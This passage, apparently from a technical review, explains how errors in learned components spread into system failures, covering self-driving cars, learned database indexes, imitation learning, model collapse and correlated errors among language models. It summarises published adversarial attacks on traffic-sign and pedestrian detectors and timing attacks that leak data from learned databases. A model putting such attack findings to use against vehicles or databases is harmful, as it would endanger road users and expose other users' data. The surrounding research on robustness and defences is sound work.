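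The attacks succeeded in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames but caused no violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph, excluding cases in which the car did not stop reliably even without an attack. The car still stopped because the detector found the sign often enough and early enough for the tracker to register it before the car had to brake. During one attack, for example, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

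The 71.2% overstates the attack's effect. It is the plain average over the nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, never found a sign beyond 20 metres, even an unaltered one. By the same average, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign in about 66% of frames. The attack added only five points, all from the last 10 metres, where a car at 25 mph that has not started to brake can no longer stop in time. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 did slightly better on the altered sign.

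Wang and colleagues then designed attacks around the whole system, concentrating on the distances at which a detection still affects whether the car can stop. The average success rate at the component level rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, depending on the detector. The violation rate rose by about 70 points on average, from zero in every case to between 10% and 100%. One intermediate version raised the average success rate against YOLOv2 only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but the violation rate at 25 mph went from 0% to 90%. Within the range that matters for braking, its success rate rose from 33.1% to 54.7%.

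Four things limit the finding that the original attacks were harmless:

- **Few runs.** Each combination of attack, detector and speed had ten simulated runs. No violations in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.
- **Random misses.** The simulator dropped each detection independently within a distance range. If real misses come in longer runs, the tracker would lose the sign more often than it did here.
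- **Other settings.** One original attack did cause violations when the researchers changed the tracker and the brakes. At 35 mph, with gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with R = 6 and in 50% with R = 5. With hard braking it never did.
- **Pedestrians.** An earlier attack that hides a person with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the system-aware version caused them in 82%.

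The distances explain the braking result. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes 36 metres, and this attack hid the sign in 96% to 100% of frames beyond 30 metres. Hard braking takes 20 metres, and the attack hid the sign in only 0.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. (The difference between R = 5 and R = 6 is five runs against two, which could easily be chance.) The original T-shirt also worked at the distances that matter, hiding the pedestrian from YOLOv2 in 86% to 96% of frames between 15 and 30 metres. So the published stop-sign attacks were harmless mainly because they hid the sign at distances that didn't affect whether the car stopped in time, but those distances can matter for a different car or target.

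### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Few research papers study attacks whose effects reach the whole system. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) narrows 9,748 papers on attacks against autonomous vehicles to the 21 that attacked a learned model and reported what the vehicle then did. It classifies them by 12 features, such as the model under attack, the attacker's knowledge and the result for the vehicle. Eighteen of the papers concern cars and three drones. Most of the experiments took place in simulation, and none attacked the learned parts of localisation or control.

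The taxonomy describes two ways a wrong prediction can lead to a system failure. In a *targeted* chain, the attacker chooses a particular error because it leads to a particular failure, such as a steering error that takes the car out of its lane. In an *untargeted* chain, the attacker causes any error and observes what the vehicle does. Targeted chains are more effective, but they require knowledge of the system that attackers often lack. In most of the 21 papers, the attacker knew everything about the model but almost nothing about the system around it.

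The taxonomy can't show how often component errors turn into system failures, because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that reported no system-level failure. Some of those papers reported the model's wrong answers but not how the vehicle behaved.

### Tests with another simulator and with production cars

Wu and colleagues repeated the stop-sign test in a different simulator, using one of Wang and colleagues' system-aware attacks. Their car begins to stop after three detections within a short time, two of them in consecutive frames. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch on the sign, the share of missed stops rose quickly with speed, perhaps because a faster car gets fewer frames of the sign and needs more room to brake. Matching the patch's brightness to its surroundings weakens the attack, but at 40 km/h the undefended car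 still missed more than half of its stops with a partial match and over 10% with a full match.

Production cars were much harder to fool than research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not know which detectors the cars used, so they generated the attack signs using two public detectors instead. They then printed the signs and drove towards them at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They tested five combinations of car and sign type, for a total of 30 tests of three runs each. The attacks failed in every run of 28 tests and succeeded in every run of the other two, both of which targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which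 had transferred the attacks between research models.

A run counted as a successful attack if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. This measure is closer to a system-level outcome than a per-frame score, but it does not show whether any of the cars would have driven past a stop line.

Three of the four cars also have a much longer memory than an ordinary tracker. When the researchers showed them a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it, these cars still had it in memory a minute later, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it. To make a false sign appear, it only has to succeed once. If the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability f_i, then

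P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, the probability that it hides a real sign at all five is 3%, and the probability that it makes a false sign appear at least once is 97%. The outcome can also be certain with the same 50% average across frames. If the attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, it never hides the real sign throughout, but it always makes the false sign appear at some point.

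Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the three attacks in this way, using their own outdoor measurements of attacks made with full knowledge of the detector. The average per-frame success rates were 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5%, but the estimated chances of hiding the sign for a whole approach were 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%.

The results from the four cars give little support to their plausible suggestion that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on real cars. The one car without the long memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that any attack fooled has the long memory. The formula also multiplies the probabilities as if success at one moment were independent of success at the next. A car travelling at 5 mph takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so if the successes were independent, an attack would almost certainly have failed at some point.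 Yet two attacks succeeded in all three runs. A simpler explanation may be that a printed pattern either works against a given car's detector or does not, and usually does not.

A car does not always stop when its detector reports a false stop sign. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore printed T-shirts that made a detector label them as stop signs. Several patterns produced a high rate of wrong labels, yet the car kept driving. The paper leaves the reason for future work. The formula for false signs applies only if the system stores a sign after a brief detection and then acts on it.

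### Errors that grow between modules

A tracker treats false objects the same way as real ones, so it can also prolong an error. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines 121 papers on sensor attacks and includes a graph for each attack, showing how one error must lead to another before the vehicle does anything dangerous. In its scheme, trackers usually correct brief faults but can turn an intermittent false detection into a continuous false track.

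The next module, *prediction*, estimates where other road users will be a few seconds later, and it can turn a small error into a large one. If the tracker wrongly gives a vehicle in the next lane a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, a three-second prediction puts the vehicle 1.5 metres closer to the car's path, which may be enough to place it in the car's lane. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on lidar that exploits this step. Making a false object appear directly in front of a modern lidar is difficult, but a false vehicle farther away can make the planner brake hard if its apparent movement leads to a predicted collision.

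Errors can also enter through sensor data that cars share with each other. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an attack in which one participant falsifies the position data it shares. When the attack shifted a vehicle's apparent position from the next lane into the victim car's lane, the victim braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 clear roads, losing 52% of its speed within a second on average. Shifting a stopped vehicle's apparent position out of the lane had the opposite effect, and in the worst case the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before a collision. A modest position error can completely change the planner's decision because that decision depends on which side of a lane boundary a vehicle is on.

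*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) compared simulated drives with and without traffic violations. Perception performance was 15.4% lower on average in the drives with violations. Perception errors may have caused the violations, but difficult traffic could also have caused both the errors and the violations.

Adding a second type of sensor can stop an error before it reaches the tracker. If an attack removes an object from the lidar data, for example, the camera may still detect it. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combines sensors. The published success rates of the other 55 may therefore be a poor guide to how well those attacks work on cars that combine sensors.

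### The crash in Tempe

Software can also detect an object in good time and still fail to use what it has recorded about it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tampered with anything. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its official investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

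Fortune (2019) reported from the board's findings that the car's radar first registered her about 5.6 seconds before the impact. A count of missed detections would therefore have shown little wrong. But the software first classified her as a vehicle. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it then kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and that neither prediction nor planning produced a reasonable way to avoid her.

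The changing labels did so much damage because the system discarded the tracking history whenever the classification changed, then calculated a new path for her without the earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so software that keeps starting again cannot detect that someone is steadily crossing the road. A new label therefore had much the same effect as R misses in a row have on a stop sign, even though the sensors were detecting her. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

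The system identified the pedestrian as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then it was too late to brake safely, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Uber had also built in a one-second delay between recognising a danger and acting on it, so that false alarms would not make the car brake. Such a filter also delays the response to real dangers, and a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres in one second. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system might have prevented the collision, but it was not active, according to the board's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The human operator did not brake in time.

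### Databases that return the right answer

An error can also harm a system without changing its output. Some databases now use learned models only to save time or memory. A *learned index*, for example, estimates where a record is stored. In a table of a million records with evenly spread keys, a key 30% of the way through the range should be near position 300,000, so the database starts searching there. If the estimate is wrong, the search takes longer, but the database still finds the right record, so checking only the answers would not reveal the error.

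*Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for working out which attacks on such a model become attacks on the system. The first step is to list the learned components, the new paths along which they carry information, and any limits on how badly they can perform. The second is to identify which known attacks each component is open to: inputs that cause a wrong prediction, poisoned training data, or leaks of what the model was trained on. The last is to "lift" these attacks to the system by asking who can reach the component and what they would gain. Potential attackers are often other users of the same database, who have ordinary accounts and see only how long their own queries take.

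This last step is harder than attacking a model directly. The attacker cannot see the model's predictions and can influence its inputs only through ordinary requests. Someone who alters a stop sign has a similar problem, because they control the scene but not the image that reaches the detector.

Schuster and colleagues carried out three such attacks on published designs. One target was ALEX, a learned index that is fast on average but has no worst-case guarantee. They found a series of inputs that made its memory use grow exponentially, which crashed it within seconds on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and in about ten minutes on one with 512. The B-tree, a conventional index, is slower on average but guarantees that the time for most operations grows only logarithmically with the number of records.

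PGM, another learned index, does have worst-case guarantees, averaged over a series of operations, which should protect it against a crash of this kind. But the attackers could still time searches for their own keys to learn something about how other users' keys were distributed.

The third attack did not need the model to make a mistake. It targeted BAO, a *query optimiser* that Microsoft uses in production. A query optimiser chooses the sequence of operations a database uses to answer a question, and BAO learns from past queries so that similar ones run faster. An attacker can therefore run a query, time it, and reliably infer whether somebody has run it before. Better predictions would not close this leak and might make it worse, because the attacker is measuring the speedup that the model was built to provide.

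## How errors grow when outputs shape later inputs

A stop-sign detector affects its later inputs only through the car's speed. A component that steers affects them much more. Suppose engineers record camera images and steering angles while a person drives, then train a network to predict the angles from the images. This is *behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of *imitation learning*. A careful driver stays near the centre of the lane, so nearly all the training images show the road from there. If the network steers slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the road from a position the driver rarely took. The network is less accurate on such images, so its next error is likely to be larger. The network's steering has caused a distribution shift without an attacker or a change in the weather.

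### A cost that grows with the square of the time

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how badly these errors can accumulate. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1 (say, 1 if the car is off the road). The network chooses a different action from the expert's in an average fraction ε of steps, measured on the situations, or *states*, that the expert encounters.

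Until its first mistake, the network does what the expert would have done, so it meets the same states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate at that step on the expert's states. After that, the network may be somewhere the training data do not cover, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. There are at most T of these, so

extra cost ≤ Σₜ ε_t × T = εT × T = εT²

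With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If someone put the car back on the expert's path after every mistake, the network would make only εT = 0.1 mistakes on average.

The bound is somewhat loose. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, on average about half the steps remain after the first mistake, and the same argument gives about 5. But quadratic growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous answer, so one error makes later answers wrong until another error cancels it. For ε = 0.001, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

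### How DAgger trains on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), which collects training examples where the network actually goes:

1. Record the expert and train a first network on the recording.
2. Let the network drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new network on everything, and return to step 2.

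After the last round, the engineers keep the network that does best on validation data.

To see why this helps, let ε now be the error rate on the network's own states. Compare a run in which the network drives all the way with one in which the expert takes over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until the expert drives throughout. Each earlier handover changes the cost only if the network and the expert disagree at that step. If one mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert drives from then on, adding up the T changes gives

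extra cost ≤ uεT

If the expert can recover immediately, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. If a single mistake can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again.

DAgger finds a suitable network because each round's network is the best fit to all the states collected so far. For certain loss functions, online learning theory shows that the networks' average loss, with each network measured on the states it reaches itself, approaches the loss of the single best network for the whole collection. At least one network must do as well as this average. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The best network may still make more errors on this varied collection than on the expert's states alone, so the comparison of 10 with 0.1 assumes that ε stays the same.

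Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and included few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary learner often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger eventually gave its learner examples of how to get free.

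The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where each predicted letter was an input to the next prediction. Ordinary training got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger got 85.5%. The previous letter was only a small part of the input, so a wrong letter had a limited effect on later predictions.

### When feedback corrects the error

The quadratic bound assumes the worst about what follows a mistake, but feedback often corrects it. Let x be the car's distance from the lane centre. Suppose that steering multiplies the existing distance by a at each step, and the network's error adds at most e:

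|x_next| ≤ a|x| + e

If a = 0.9 and e = 1 cm, a car that starts in the centre never strays more than e/(1 − a) = 10 cm from it, however long it drives. If a = 1.1, it can be 1.6 metres away after 30 steps.

A learned component's errors also tend to grow as its inputs become less familiar. If the error at distance x from the lane centre is at most e + k|x|, and each correction leaves a fraction a of the distance, the distance stays below e/(1 − a − k), provided a + k is less than 1. With e = 1 cm, a = 0.9 and k = 0.05, the limit is 20 cm. With k = 0.15, a + k exceeds 1 and the errors can outgrow the corrections. It is hard to estimate k from accuracy on the expert's images, because nearly all of them come from the lane centre.

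Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a general version. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as the steering network. Suppose that under the learned policy, the effect of any disturbance is at most C times its original size and shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at each step. Then

error in use ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × error on the expert's states

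where both errors are totals over the task and L limits how sharply the policy's action can change with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30 for a task of any length. The condition applies to the learned policy. An expert who keeps the car stable does not guarantee that an approximate copy will.

### Stable systems that a copy makes unstable

Ross and Bagnell's bound is based on how often the learner disagrees with the expert, which works when there are only a few possible actions. A steering angle can take any value, and a network that is 0.1 degrees off at every step disagrees with the expert 100% of the time, so the bound becomes useless. For continuous actions, one has to measure how large the errors are and how the system responds to them.

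Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them. In the systems they construct, any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can produce errors that grow at least in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 131. This result applies to smooth policies that use only the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For some systems that are unstable when left alone, errors grow at least in proportion to 2^T, and no choice of policy avoids this.

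The proof centers on two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. The expert's demonstrations look identical in both because they never show a deviation in one particular direction. In one version of the example, each step multiplies such a deviation by 1.5 + r in the first system and by −0.875 + r in the second, where r is the learner's response. For the deviation to shrink, r must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second, so no value of r works for both.

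Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe. But the first is stable only because movement in its other direction counteracts the deviation. The expert's actions cancel this effect and replace it with a direct correction. The learner copies the cancellation from the demonstrations, which contain no examples of the correction.

When the researchers trained policies on such a system, validation loss fell while performance in use got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy. The researchers designed the system to be difficult, so the result rules out a general guarantee but does not show that ordinary robots behave this way. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a more physical example, using a standard mathematical model of a plasma. An arbitrarily small imitation error can make an unstable wave, absent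 from the demonstrations, grow exponentially. A method similar to DAgger limits the growth to a polynomial.

### Planned sequences and disturbed demonstrations

DAgger requires letting a half-trained policy act and having an expert label new states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that require neither.

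With **action chunking**, the policy plans several actions from one observation and carries them out before taking another. If the system is stable when left alone, deviations shrink during the chunk, and the policy cannot amplify them by reacting. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks in such systems, the error in use stays within a constant factor of the training error, whatever the length of the task. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy requests. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the strength of that controller's response affects the growth of imitation errors. Acting without new observations is dangerous in an unstable system, and chunking made performance much worse on a simulated running robot.

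**Noise injection** works in unstable systems too. Engineers disturb the expert's actions during some demonstrations but record the actions the expert intended, so the data show how to recover. The disturbances change the expert's usual path, so the training set also needs undisturbed runs. The bound on the error then grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. In simulated robot tasks, this method needed only one round of data collection to do about as well as DAgger. The proof of the bound assumes the system and the expert respond smoothly, which excludes some abrupt behaviour.

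Researchers disagree about how much compounding errors matter in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to screw a leg into a table, using a scripted expert whose actions depended only on information also available to the policy. With 100 demonstrations, the policy did best when it carried out four actions per observation, which suggests that compounding errors mattered. With 200 or more, compounding errors had a modest influence.

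Human demonstrators caused a different problem. They pause and repeat movements for reasons that a policy with two frames of memory cannot detect, so the robot sometimes lined up the leg repeatedly without inserting it. Chunking helped by committing the robot to a plan. Three rounds of a DAgger variant fixed missed insertions but not the endless repetition. A longer memory helped more. After training on 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert that imitated these habits, policies with long memories and frequent observations succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy.

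Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that chunking helped even when the policy could see everything relevant. They trained on only 50 or 100 demonstrations in that test, so the two results may be compatible, with compounding errors mattering most when demonstrations are scarce. Zeng and colleagues tested more data and DAgger on only one simulated task, which is weak evidence about cars. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise concludes that success in a closed loop depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy meets in use.

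### Predictions that change what they predict

A slower loop runs through retraining. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this with a distribution D(θ), which depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. Retraining picks the parameters that fit the data produced under the previous model:

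θ_next = the θ′ that minimises the average loss on D(θ)

The following example comes from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added. Suppose 70% of high-risk applicants default before the bank uses any model, and every percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate. The first model predicts 70%, and the rate rises to 74%. A model retrained on that result predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. Further retraining settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. Monitoring would show a perfectly calibrated model, even though the model raised the default rate by five points.

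A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest loss. If low-risk applicants mirror the high-risk group, their default rate is 30% and falls as predictions fall. Squared error is then lowest when the model predicts 83.3% for the high-risk group, whose default rate becomes 76.7%. The prediction is too high, but it makes outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Minimising the loss would thus push more high-risk applicants into default.

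Retraining can also fail to converge. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts congestion and crowd onto it otherwise. Each new model, retrained on the resulting traffic, learns to predict the opposite of the last, and the forecasts alternate forever.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

s < γ/β

Here s is the *sensitivity*, an upper bound on how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction, and its gradient must change by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data. In the bank example, each retraining shrinks the remaining gap to one fifth of its previous size. If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. Large neural networks usually lack the required curvature, so the theorem does not apply to them, though retraining may still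 converge.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. It also converged faster in the paper's experiments.

### Models trained on model output

*Generative models*, which produce text or images, can shape later inputs more directly when their output becomes training data for their successors. The resulting loss of quality over successive generations is called *model collapse*. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence of degradation in image generators, code models and language models, and describes theoretical work in which rare cases disappear first.

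Sampling alone can make models lose rare cases when they learn from earlier models' outputs. Suppose that 1% of real photographs show a rare kind of road sign, and each generation of models learns from 100 pictures made by the previous one. Even if the first model reproduces the real frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its 100 pictures shows the sign. If that happens, a successor that learns only from those pictures cannot recover it. Larger samples slow the loss, but no later generation adds new information about real signs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise identifies the progressive loss of information about the real distribution as the main cause of model collapse.

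*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when training includes too little fresh real data, and that it is inevitable with synthetic data alone. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse occurred when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when each generation's synthetic data was added to the existing data. In the road-sign example, adding data this way keeps the original photographs in every training set. After nine synthetic generations, each the same size as the original set, those photographs make up only a tenth of the data, but they still include the rare sign.

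Accumulation prevents the runaway loss but not all of the damage. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a result in which the final model was still worse than one trained only on real data, because synthetic examples had come to dominate. Another way to avoid collapse is to add only a small share of the latest model's output to the real data. Both approaches are easiest for developers who know which of their data are real. Developers often don't know this about text collected from the web, and *SynthSentry* notes that the earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for telling whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated.

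## How one unusual condition makes several parts fail together

If one detector misses too many objects, engineers can add a second and let the car brake when either reports something. The National Academies committee suggested backing up cameras with radar and lidar for this reason. If each detector misses 1% of objects and the misses are independent, both miss the same object in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases, a hundredfold improvement.

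Now suppose that each detector misses 0.1% of objects in clear weather and 90.1% in fog, and that fog is present 1% of the time. Each still misses 1% overall. But even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both detectors miss the same object with probability

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.901² ≈ 0.0081

or 0.81%. This is 81 times the figure for independent detectors, and hardly better than one detector alone. A third detector of the same kind would lower it only to 0.73%. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*: several parts fail together because one condition affects them all.

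More generally, let m₁(c) and m₂(c) be the two miss rates in conditions c, and m₁ and m₂ their averages over all conditions. If the misses are independent once the conditions are fixed,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + Cov(m₁(c), m₂(c))

The covariance is positive when both detectors tend to do badly in the same conditions. Testing each detector separately and reporting its average gives m₁ and m₂ but not the covariance, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.81%.

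The covariance can also be negative, which is the argument for *diversity*, or combining parts with different weaknesses. Suppose the first detector fails in fog as before, while the second works in fog but misses 90.1% of objects in low sun. Low sun is also present 1% of the time, and never together with fog. Both detectors then miss the same object in 0.0019% of cases, about a fifth as often as if their misses were independent.

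Combining detectors that make different errors can increase false alarms. If each of two detectors reports a non-existent object in 1% of cases, a car that brakes when either one reports an object will brake unnecessarily in up to 2% of cases. If the two detectors had identical false alarms, the rate would stay at 1%.

### Programs written separately

Long before learned components were common, software engineers tested the assumption that components fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions are each wrong on 1% of inputs and fail independently, at least two are wrong on only 0.03%.

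*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this idea. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version then went through one million automated tests, according to Ganssle, an embedded-systems engineer. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that each version was extremely reliable on its own, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. The programmers had not shared code, so a plausible explanation is that some inputs were hard for everyone, much as fog is hard for both detectors.

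Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the programming problem they had set, but some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Several versions can still be better than one. Teaching notes from the University of Washington describe the possible benefit as additive, not multiplicative.

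Independence is also nearly impossible to prove where it would matter most. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Two versions that each fail three times in 100,000 hours would together meet that requirement if they failed independently, and testing each one takes only about 100,000 failure-free hours. Assuming independence therefore replaces almost all of the testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

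N-version programming has become popular again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions of a program written to one specification. If the same model writes every version, its tendencies may also make them fail together, in addition to the inputs that are hard for everyone.

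### Attackers as a common cause

Averaging the miss rate over different weather makes sense only if nobody can control the conditions. An attacker who can create a condition as bad as fog whenever a car approaches makes both detectors miss 81% of the time, even if that condition is rare in nature.

Attackers can often make two models of the same kind fail together because adversarial inputs transfer between them. Adding a different type of sensor makes the attack harder, but the sensors still observe the same object. In 2021, Cao and colleagues optimised the shape of a 3D-printed object, such as a traffic cone, so that detectors using camera and lidar data both missed it. The shape affects both the camera image and the laser returns, unlike a printed pattern, which changes only the camera image.

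Crawford and colleagues' "adversarial bugs", which fool one network but not its retrained copies, suggest how much a second network can help. Comparing the copies' answers would expose many attacks that make very small changes to the image, but almost none that make the larger changes benchmarks commonly allow.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

Many language models from different companies have learned from overlapping text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two related models from Meta's Llama family did so 97% of the time, and so did some apparently unrelated pairs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Two models picking randomly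 among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing two weak models with two strong ones may lower each one's error rate but make the second less useful as a check on the first. Wrong answer keys in the benchmarks could explain part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong for the same answer, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's counted errors.

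Correlated errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on 95% of questions. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

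The paper adds that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. This conclusion is too strong, because if each question has four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of questions.

For numerical forecasts, a simple formula gives the benefit of averaging. If k forecasters have errors of the same average size and every pair of errors has correlation r, then

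variance of the average error / variance of one error = r + (1 − r)/k

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three forecasters reduces the typical error (its standard deviation) by only 8% compared with using one. The reduction would be 32% at a correlation of 0.2, which is within the 0.1 to 0.3 range the paper cites for people.

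Some of the 0.77 correlation would arise even without a shared flaw. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, because both are off by the same amount whichever way it lands. The comparison with people is therefore reliable only if the human figures come from equally unpredictable questions. Leakage does not explain the correlation, which rose slightly to 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data.

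Panels of models that grade other models' work face the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study called *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Under the formula above, nine judges would be worth two independent ones if their correlation were about 0.44. Different models can also fail together because of an external cause, such as every agent in a team receiving the same false document.

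Diversity still helps in some settings. In Ovadia and colleagues' study, averaging ten separately trained networks greatly improved calibration on distorted pictures, even though the networks had the same design and training data. Better calibration helps a system recognise doubtful answers, but the networks may still make the same mistakes.

### Hundreds of cars with the same software

A fleet of robotaxis is an extreme case of shared weaknesses, because all the cars run essentially the same software. Their failures can also overload the people who help them remotely. If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment, independently of the others, about eight need help at once and the number hardly ever exceeds 20, so 20 employees are plenty. If a citywide event raises the chance to 20%, about 160 cars need help at once, and most of them have to wait even though each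 may be behaving as its designers intended.

Cars waiting for help can block the road, stopping others and adding to the demand for help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, has had three large disruptions there since December 2025. The first can be reconstructed fairly well from public evidence, the other two much less so.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

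Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

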